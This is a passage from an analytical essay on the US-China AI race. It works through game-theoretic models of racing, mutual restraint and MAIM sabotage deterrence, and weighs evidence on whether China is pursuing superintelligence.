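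A state that pauses takes no risk, while a state that races and wins gets a safe system with probability s, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85. They based the 15% chance of an unsafe system on their reading of surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Racing buys speed. Let p be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, so that p is one half for equals. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's odds of winning are multiplied by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and σ stands for uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. Call the racer's improved chance p′. Against a rival that pauses, a state gets

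- p + (1 − p)(1 − W) if it pauses
- p′[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p′)(1 − W) if it races

Solving for C, pausing is at least as good when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)](1 − e^−B)(1 − p) − 1

If this holds for both states, a mutual pause is a Nash equilibrium. The same steps for a rival that races give a second condition:

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)](e^B − 1)(1 − p) − 1

A state that meets both conditions should pause whatever the other does.

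If two equal rivals are in a winner-takes-all race with σ = 0.1, then B = 1.5, and racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The first threshold is (1/0.15)(0.777)(0.5) − 1, or 1.59. The second is (0.85/0.15)(3.482)(0.5) − 1, or 8.86. A safe loss is worth 0 here, so C is how much worse catastrophe is than defeat, as a multiple of the gap between defeat and victory. The game changes with C, as the four payoffs at several values of C show.

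| C | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Stag hunt | 79% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Stag hunt | 31% |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pausing is always best | None |

People do differ this much about C. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" implies a C of about zero. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which implies a very high C.

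A smaller first-mover advantage makes restraint easier. If the loser gets 30% of what the winner gets, the first threshold drops from 1.59 to 0.81. A lead affects the two states differently. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it will pause even against a racing rival once C reaches 1.35, but the follower will not pause until C reaches 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call subversion. This looks a lot like what Amodei fears from China, though in the model the leader still wins 62% of the time.

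In this model, someone always reaches superintelligence, even when both states pause, so "pause" is closer to careful development than to a ban. The R of 0.50 reflects equal chances of winning safely and being dominated safely. A ban that kept both countries from building superintelligence would have a different value, and a government that dreaded domination might prefer it.

The model also has only one round, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two developers adjust their speed continuously, with a risk of disaster that grows as capabilities get further ahead of safety. They find a similar pattern. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but restraint is not. When it is moderate, both are equilibria, and when it is high, only restraint is. Restraint is harder to sustain if developers can hide new capabilities for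 a while. Fudenberg and Koh model companies that care only about profit, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China.

### Whether slowing down makes AI safer

The argument so far assumes that racing creates the danger. Supporters of racing often reply that researchers learn to control advanced AI by working on it, so slowing down would delay both the danger and the means of controlling it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level before stronger ones replace them. They add that much safety research consists of tests for danger, which are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails one.

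They also point out that making AI obedient would remove only one of the five risks they list. Somebody could still use an obedient AI to seize power, or a rival could start a preventive war. Rapid disruptions could pile up until societies broke down, or people could gradually hand over decisions to AI until they had no control left. Countries need laws, treaties and institutions to deal with most of these risks, and faster chips do not speed up legislative debate.

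Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead in AI would be enough for one country to dominate the other. If capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. Getting fifteen levels ahead would be hard when the rival can steal models, copy them or sabotage the leader's data centres.

They track the effect of these arguments in four payoff matrices. The numbers show only the order of preference.

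| After the argument that ... | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting point) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| cooperation is feasible and has benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first argument leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. The second lowers T to equal R, so restraint is as good as racing only if a state is certain that its rival will also hold back. Only the last step, which raises the value of cooperation, makes the game a stag hunt. Restraint is then the better choice if a state thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above one third. Someone who thinks an agreement with Beijing would yield little beyond the absence of a race can accept the earlier steps without concluding that the game is a stag hunt.

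They could have reached this result more directly by also subtracting the danger of haste from T, as Root does with accumulating risks. Lowering T by one point would be enough to turn the third row into a stag hunt.

### Leaders who do not see the danger

In these games, leaders act on the payoffs they believe they face. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he also thought winning would help to deal with the risks. So he thinks the danger is small and that it is safe to lead. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that some of Trump's allies consider the warnings self-serving. Garekar also thinks global cooperation is unlikely before a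 major incident.

Roussel's model shows how much this matters. Keep the worked case as it was, including the speed that racing buys, and change only the risk that leaders see in it. At 15%, a mutual pause is stable once C reaches 1.59. At 5% the threshold is 6.77, and at 1% it is about 38. (In the paper's own formula a smaller risk also buys less speed, so the threshold at 5% is only 2.93. But a leader who thinks the experts are exaggerating believes that the same shortcuts are safer, not that they save less time.)

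A mutual pause can fail if just one government thinks the risk is low. Suppose C is 4 for both governments, but Beijing sees a 15% risk and Washington sees 1%. Washington would race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would join a mutual pause, but it would not pause alone unless C were at least 8.86, so it would race too.

Roussel and colleagues answer that perceptions are changing. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November. They also cite the government safety institutes that followed, and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is good evidence about researchers and the public, but weaker evidence about the people who would have to order a pause, since much of the official activity dates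 from 2023 and 2024 and the American part began under Joe Biden.

The political scientist James Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses, which were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. With so much at stake, they think it foolish to ignore warnings about superintelligence even if they are probably unfounded. That may well be good advice, but it will not persuade a leader who has heard the warnings and thinks the people giving them want to hold back their competitors.

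Katzke and Futerman's argument is more persuasive here, because the danger of war does not depend on AI being hard to control. Even if Trump is certain that American AI will always obey him, the Chinese government may still fear what he will order it to do. The more he insists that whoever wins the AI race will prevail, the more reason he gives Beijing to believe it. A leader who expects a smaller prize, such as better weapons and faster growth with nuclear deterrence intact, can reject the argument but also loses the case for racing whatever the risk, because the country could survive coming second. Katzke and Futerman do not object to a country that only wants to keep a general lead in technology.

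The remaining belief is that a lead is safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should get well ahead and then use part of its lead to work on safety, much as Amodei proposes now. Rendall and colleagues say this plan needs three things to go right. China must let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. Washington must then frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm it with tolerable losses. And whoever is president at that point must want to use the lead for safety. They doubt the current administration would, because it seeks global dominance in AI and has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do as its makers intend.

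These researchers do not claim that a government already certain that its rival is determined to race should hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what such a government should do, because they think no government has that certainty and that a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race will start one.

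Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments unwilling to agree to a slowdown could do safety research and give away the results. No country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, for much the same reason during the Cold War. Sharing safety research requires no treaty or trust. In Roussel's model, however, anything that makes racing safer without slowing it also raises the threshold for a pause. But if the two countries are going to race anyway, cutting the risk from 15% to 5% is still worthwhile.

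## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that doubts its rival's restraint can try to deter it by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if either the United States or China tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, the other would sabotage the project, and that both should make this threat clear enough that neither tries. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

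As in the Manhattan trap, China would have a reason to stop an American project before it was finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that China probably could, because frontier AI depends on enormous, hot data centers full of expensive chips, companies with lax security, and supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

Under MAIM, a state only has to believe that its rival is watching and willing to act, whereas in a stag hunt it has to trust its rival to hold back. Both countries could keep building a great deal of ordinary AI. The rest of the strategy is to stay competitive and keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer MAIM to a race because mutual threats slow AI development in both countries, while racing speeds it up.

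### The ladder

The responses escalate in steps. A state begins with espionage and moves on to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. Open cyberattacks come next, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons for escalating gradually: the target gets several chances to back down, and the attacker may find that a mild measure was enough.

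Hendrycks and his co-authors also want the two governments to discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, avoid heavily fortifying their AI projects, and work towards inspections. They want data centres built far from cities, so that one could be struck without killing civilians. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that these measures make the temptation less dangerous.

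### A game in three moves

Suppose the United States either holds back or bids for superintelligence. If it bids, China either waits or sabotages the project. If China sabotages it, the United States either retaliates or does not respond. The roles could be reversed. The payoffs are invented for illustration and are relative to a world in which nobody bids.

| Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
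| No bid | 0 | 0 |
| Bid, and China waits | 10 | −10 |
| Bid, and sabotage works | −4 | −1 |
| Bid, and sabotage fails | 10 | −11 |
| Retaliation after any sabotage | a further −20 | a further −20 |

The United States loses 4 if sabotage succeeds, which represents the data centres it can no longer use. China loses 1 by attempting sabotage, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

We solve this game by working backward from the last move. Retaliating would lower the United States' payoff by 20 and would not bring the project back, so the United States does not retaliate. China anticipates this when it decides whether to sabotage. If its sabotage works with probability s, its expected payoff is −11 + 10s from sabotage and −10 from waiting, so it sabotages when s is above 10%. The United States expects a payoff of 10 − 14s from a bid that it foresees China will sabotage, so it holds back only when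 s is above 10/14, or about 71%.

| Chance that sabotage works | China's response to a bid | Value of bidding to the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Wait | 10 | The bid goes ahead |
| 50% | Sabotage | 3 | The bid goes ahead and China attacks it |
| 80% | Sabotage | −1.2 | No bid |

Only the last row shows deterrence. Between 10% and 71%, the threat fails to deter and China carries it out, which is close to the mutual sabotage that Root's model predicts.

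Higher stakes widen this range. If the prize for the United States and the loss for China were both 100 instead of 10, China would attack even with a 1% chance of success, and the United States would bid unless sabotage was more than 96% likely to work. This is a problem for MAIM, because the enormous prize is also the reason to expect sabotage.

### Sabotage that works

Critics at RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, objected that a state that gives up its programme ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage. In the game, this changes the −4 to 0, and the United States then gains by bidding unless sabotage is certain to work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that bids anyway. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, it might choose less provocative methods, and if it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its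 intentions. They also doubt that any state would press on regardless of the consequences. Still, most of their reply describes a race that continues more slowly under attack, which falls well short of the original promise that neither side would bid.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. If the United States loses 1 rather than 4 from a sabotaged bid, the threshold for deterrence rises from 71% to 91%. The United States might also try again. If sabotage works four times in five, the chance that at least one of three attempts escapes it is 49%.

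China could also threaten non-AI targets. If attacking them raised the American loss from 4 to 30, a 25% chance of success would be enough to deter. Deterrence theorists call this punishment, as opposed to denial, which only threatens to make the project fail. MIRI thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, and that this would make MAIM much more likely to end in a war nobody could control.

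The targets may also be too numerous or too well hidden to sabotage. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that developers might spread training across many places or move it underground.

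Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would slow a developer down. This is a good reply as long as both points remain true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missiles will remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data centre while its rival is still building it, or that the two states could agree to keep their compute concentrated and exposed.

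### A line both sides can see

Sabotage can stop a bid only if China notices the bid early enough. If China notices three out of four bids in time, and its sabotage works nine times in ten, a bid fails 67.5% of the time. That is just under the 71% needed to deter the United States, so it bids.

The main red line that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is an "intelligence recursion," in which thousands of AIs design the next generation of AI with no human involvement. They distinguish this from people doing AI research with AI's help. But a company can move gradually from one to the other, and Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China would act. Amodei describes companies in 2026 as already using AI to build more capable AI, which suggests that the gradual move toward the red line has begun.

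MIRI also objects that fully automated research is about the latest red line anyone could draw. The breakout time from permitted work to a decisive advantage might be too short for a foreign government to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if those projections proved too optimistic. MIRI would start with earlier lines, on advanced chip production or the concentration of compute in data centres. These would be easier to monitor but would hold back a lot of useful AI.

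When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they had not expected it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits, uses this case to argue that counting chips and data centres can miss progress from better algorithms. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers will recognise the threshold before superintelligence arrives.

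Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. As MIRI points out, this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or non-AI targets, but it would then be relying on deterrence by punishment again.

### A threat worth carrying out

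The game assumed that the United States would never retaliate, but China can't be sure of that. When sabotage works 80% of the time, China's expected payoff from it is 7 higher than from waiting. If retaliation would lower China's payoff by 20, a 35% chance of retaliation cancels that gain. If the chance is higher, China waits and the United States can bid without being sabotaged.

Wildeford and Delaney think China might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war by sabotaging American AI projects. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat, about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, to show that a vague red line can deter. But if the threat deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on AI data centres,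 and MAIM works only if China is willing to carry those out.

The comment defending MAIM accepts that a state could protect its project by threatening all-out retaliation, which it calls "effective hardening" and describes as plausible but destabilising. A state would be most likely to carry out this threat if it expected to rebuild and wanted to deter the next attack. The three-move game leaves out this deterrent benefit.

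Public opinion also matters, because training AI is normal business and bombing a data centre would shock almost everyone. The RAND critics call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of a bid for total dominance, and regard sabotage as self-defence. They expect opinion to change as governments come to understand superintelligence, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Until then, a leader who ordered a strike would have to justify it with secret evidence.

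### Safety for the state that holds back

Deterrence also fails if a country that holds back is too likely to be sabotaged anyway. Suppose again that sabotage works 80% of the time, so that bidding is worth −1.2 to the United States. If the United States holds back but China misreads an ordinary project as a bid and wrecks it, the United States loses 4, just as it would if a real bid were sabotaged. If it thinks the chance of this is above 30%, it does better to bid.

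In a hypothetical example from AI Frontiers, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and Washington mistakes this for a surge towards superintelligence. Each side might also attack first because it expected the other to. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of attacking before the evidence is clear can still increase the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja also defend some ambiguity about red lines, as long as continuing talks clarify them. Ambiguity may make a state more cautious about bidding for AI dominance, but a cautious state will also find it harder to know what will keep it safe. Inspections would help it more than threats would. Karl Mueller,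 in Perry World House's collection, lists reassurance as a way to prevent attacks on AI projects, alongside protecting them and threatening retaliation.

### Where nuclear deterrence differs

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable red line, clear warning of an attack, certainty about who launched it, and weapons that survive to hit back. They find most of these missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of the comparison unfair, because MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. A state can fear losing its project without knowing who would wreck it, so attribution matters less.

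MAIM's proponents compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison fits the logic of MAIM better than MAD does, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

The largest difference between MAIM and Cold War deterrence is the risk of waiting. In the Cold War, a government could wait out an unclear warning because its missile submarines could still retaliate after an attack. Mazarr says that MAIM inverts this logic by relying on a first strike to keep the peace. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes an AGI race with no equivalent of those submarines, so an unclear warning gives a state a reason to hurry.

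James Fearon, also writing for Perry World House, thinks nuclear deterrence will survive AGI because no country could test a disarming strike in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from networks. If Fearon is right, China loses much less when the United States gets ahead. In the game, if that loss were 1 rather than 10, China would not gain from sabotage even if it were certain to work. So the threat behind MAIM is most believable if AI can defeat nuclear deterrence, or if governments think it can. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

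### Revisions and a rival plan

Supporters of MAIM have conceded some points. The comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay acknowledges that *Superintelligence Strategy* could have been clearer about whether mutual sabotage was a prediction or a recommendation, and that poor visibility and unreliable attacks make MAIM less stable than MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja now present MAIM as a way to hold off a dangerous bid "for some years", until the two countries can build something easier to verify.

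RAND researchers have proposed nearly the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for a more resilient AI industry, drawing on what steadied the nuclear rivalry. In the game, greater resilience pushes the chance of successful sabotage below 10%. China then stops attacking, but there is also nothing to prevent the American bid.

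That is acceptable only if the bid would do China limited harm. Mazarr thinks the harm would be limited because he expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, and its benefits to take years to turn into products and weapons. By most reports, Chinese experts also don't expect China to face a decisive disadvantage soon, and they consider putting AI to use as important as having the best model.

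## The case that the race is misread

Strategies of racing, mutual restraint and threatened sabotage all assume that China wants superintelligence or soon will. Some critics think Washington has misread China, and that China is not racing towards superintelligence at all. Others think both countries have more to gain from trading chips and putting AI to work than from trying to beat each other. These arguments often appear together, but neither depends on the other. Selling chips to China could be dangerous even if it has no interest in superintelligence, and China could have a lot to lose from a halt in trade even if it is racing hard.

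### Is China racing?

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, argues that American companies are racing to AGI while China's strategy puts long-term development first. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion, from the 2026 book chapter "The most dangerous fiction", that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

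Much of the evidence that the race is misread is in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. AI Plus, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute, a step that a serious state-led AGI project would need, according to the article.

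The published plans are weak evidence by themselves, because a government with a secret project would leave it out of them. The lack of centralised compute is better evidence, since a state would struggle to hide chips on that scale. But the American government hasn't centralised the country's compute either, so by this test the United States isn't racing. The evidence counts against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but it is less informative about Chinese companies. The heads of several, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to pursue AGI.

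Transformer replies that these companies invest far less than their Western rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though sources count them differently. But low spending doesn't show that China has chosen not to race, since its spending would look much the same if it badly wanted to race but couldn't buy the chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it wouldn't make sense for them to bet everything on scale.

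China might also be taking a different route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both argue that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. If they are right, some of the robotics work that Americans would classify as manufacturing is also AGI research.

American and Chinese official statements are hard to compare because their terms differ. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds much less dramatic. Liu and Widder (2026) point out in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that the White House now uses "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general. A Chinese analyst who searched American statements for that word would badly overestimate how much Washington thinks about machines that surpass humans.

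Some evidence suggests that the race is real. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage calling the race a fiction, but it also cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. In October 2025, NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. In September 2026, Gewirtz and Sheehan judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down. Sheehan is also one of Transformer's main sources for the view that the Communist Party values AI as a tool for its economic, political and social goals. The two positions are compatible, since a government can refuse to slow down without wanting superintelligence.

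Beijing deliberates in private, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes, so outsiders have to infer its aims from public messages and revised rules. The evidence up to late 2026 fits a government that wants AI throughout its economy and hasn't bet the country's future on superintelligence, but it doesn't show what that government would do with ten times as many chips.

Some Americans who say there is a race also profit from saying so. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying to past cases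 in which groups exaggerated foreign threats when they had privileged information and something to gain. People who profit from a claim can still be right, and a false claim about China in 2017 would not show what China is doing now.

### How a false belief starts a race

Suppose both governments really have the stag hunt payoffs: 4 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 1 for restraint alone. Each knows its own payoffs but not the other's. Washington thinks there is a probability m that China is a committed racer, which would race whatever the United States did. Even if Washington fully trusts China to hold back otherwise, its confidence in Chinese restraint is only 1 − m. It therefore races when

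m > (R − T)/((R − T) + (P − S))

With these payoffs, the threshold is one half. Once Washington crosses it, China, which would have preferred restraint, gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back, so it races too. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4, though neither has chosen badly given what it believed. China will race even without seeing Washington do so if it thinks Washington has crossed the threshold.

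The mutual race then looks like proof. Suppose Washington starts with m at 0.3 and expects a China that prefers restraint to hold back 80% of the time. Its confidence in Chinese restraint is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, which is enough for it to hold back. Then China takes fright at new chip controls and speeds up. By Bayes' rule, Washington's estimate that China is a committed racer becomes

0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.68

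and its confidence in future restraint falls to about 25%, so it races. Had Washington understood that the controls would make either kind of China speed up, the same news would have left m at 0.3. This is Jervis's spiral model in numbers.

*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner 2024) describes another way the mistaken belief that China is a committed racer could become true. American companies aim their warnings at Washington, but Chinese leaders hear them too. If those leaders come to believe that falling behind in AI means permanent subjugation, they have reason to try either to catch up or to stop everyone's progress, perhaps by moving against Taiwan. In the game, the warnings lower S for China, so it needs more confidence in American restraint before it will hold back. If the warnings also convince China that winning alone would bring domination, T can rise above R, turning the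 stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma in which China would race whatever it expected the United States to do.

Werner agrees that AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage. The article accepts that companies could reasonably raise the alarm if China were fully committed and the US lagged behind. In 2024, Werner estimated that China was about a year behind. The gap has since narrowed to months, but the US is still ahead.

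Correcting the mistaken belief that China is racing helps only if the United States also prefers mutual restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, an American government that learned China wasn't racing would keep racing and expect to win more easily. And if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that American companies are mostly racing each other, they would still have reason to hurry after Washington stopped worrying about China, though they could no longer use competition with China as an argument against regulation.

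### The view from China

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who pointed out Anthropic's commercial interest in restricting Chinese models, applies Herz's account of the security dilemma to AI in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025). Xiao finds all of the dilemma's elements in the rivalry: no binding treaty or authority over AI, mutual suspicion, competitive measures that each side takes for its own protection, and less security for everyone. In Xiao's account, American suspicion grew with China's rise and with programmes such as Made in China 2025, and Washington responded with export controls, investment screening and blacklists of Chinese companies. Xiao writes that from China these measures look like attempts to contain Chinese AI, preserve American hegemony and deny China a legitimate right to technological progress.

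Xiao traces the dilemma to uncertainty about intentions, so most of the remedies aim to reduce that uncertainty. Xiao proposes that the two governments keep official channels open during crises, work together on AI safety, tell each other which areas are too sensitive for cooperation, and stop expanding those areas. The last proposal is the most useful, because a list of forbidden exports can pass for defence, but if it keeps growing it looks like containment whatever its purpose.

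Xiao's essay on military AI lists Washington's measures one by one but leaves out China's mineral controls and the Chinese army's own work on AI. American accounts often leave out American actions instead, roughly as one would expect in a security dilemma.

There is a little direct evidence that American talk of a race affects the debate inside China. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it fits Werner's mechanism.

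### What both countries gain from trade

The case for interdependence would hold even if China were racing. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, has argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips because otherwise China has a reason to build its own. The Cairo Review estimates that the controls cost Nvidia, AMD, Intel, the toolmaker ASML and others hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving less money for research. That estimate is too imprecise to weigh against any gain in security. The Cairo Review also complains that the designers of the controls almost never count AI's potential benefits for medicine or climate science, in China and elsewhere.

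The case that the race is misread is strongest if AI has no finish line. Lawfare contrasts AI with the space race, which ended with a flag on the Moon. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve true dominance. If most of AI's value comes from using it in hospitals and factories, one country's gain doesn't have to be the other's loss, and a China that relies on American chips has more to lose from a war.

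To model this, let trade be worth g to a country and suppose that defection by either side ends it. T, P and S then all fall by g, while R stays the same. In the prisoner's dilemma matrix, a g above 1 brings T below R and produces a stag hunt, as shared harm does in Root's model. But trade may be worth different amounts to the two countries. Suppose g is 0.5 for the United States and 2 for China.

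| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **China** | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | Stag hunt |

The United States races regardless of what China does. China would prefer restraint, but it expects the United States to race, so it also races and gets a payoff of 0 rather than −1. Trade sustains restraint here only if the supplier also has enough to lose.

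This is a problem for Sacks's version, in which America wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack". Such lopsided dependence helps American sales and gives Washington leverage, but it does little to restrain Washington. An essay by Eric Schmidt, the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen of Oxford argues that the United States and China can make other countries dependent on their models, chips and capital without coercion. Chinese readers can find this argument in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese version of the essay with an introduction that criticises its talk of "empires". The argument gives Chinese officials a strong reason to stop buying American chips.

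The same essay suggests that dependence runs in both directions. The United States has the best chips and models but lacks minerals and has an ageing electricity grid, while China has plenty of power and factories but lacks the most advanced chips. Each can therefore hurt the other, and since 2022 both have done so. Each time one cuts off a supply, the other has more reason to find or build a substitute, and as it succeeds, g shrinks.

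Here too, both sides have commercial interests, so knowing who profits doesn't show who is right. Nvidia wants to sell chips and gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. According to Transformer, Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, competes with the Chinese labs that the controls hold back.

The two arguments can also conflict over policy. If a lack of chips is part of the reason China isn't racing, selling it more removes one obstacle. Rendall and colleagues take Washington's decision to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a sign that the United States isn't consistently racing either. Someone who thinks the chip shortage is holding China back would see the same sales as a mistake.

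### If Beijing changes its mind

Even if a reading of China's intentions is correct now, those intentions may change. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that Beijing's political goals are fundamentally at odds with Washington's and that China is planning to invade Taiwan (NIPP, 2026). It adds that China favours arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat. These claims don't show that China wants superintelligence, but a government planning to take Taiwan would have an obvious use for a decisive weapon if it could obtain one.

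As AI develops, governments may also want different things from it. Comparing AI to electricity makes sense if the main question is how quickly factories and hospitals adopt it. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official quoted in NonZero Newsletter, argues that AI models are now the decisive tools of attack and defence in cyberspace and that losing the race has real consequences. If AI is also speeding up its own development, as Amodei reports, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does today. In the game, that would raise T. Once T exceeds R, the game is no longer a stag hunt, and understanding the rival better no longer helps. Chinese leaders can follow the same news, and an official who thinks of AI as a kind of electricity could change their mind within a year.

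How much reassurance Washington needs therefore depends on what it would lose if it trusted China and was wrong. If S is −5 instead of 1, because coming second is close to losing a war, the threshold for m falls from one half to one in eight. A fair-minded American official may well conclude from China's plans and spending that the chance of facing a committed racer, now or soon, is below one half, but it is hard to see how that evidence could lead the official to put the chance below one in eight.

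## Is the prize for being first larger than the shared danger?

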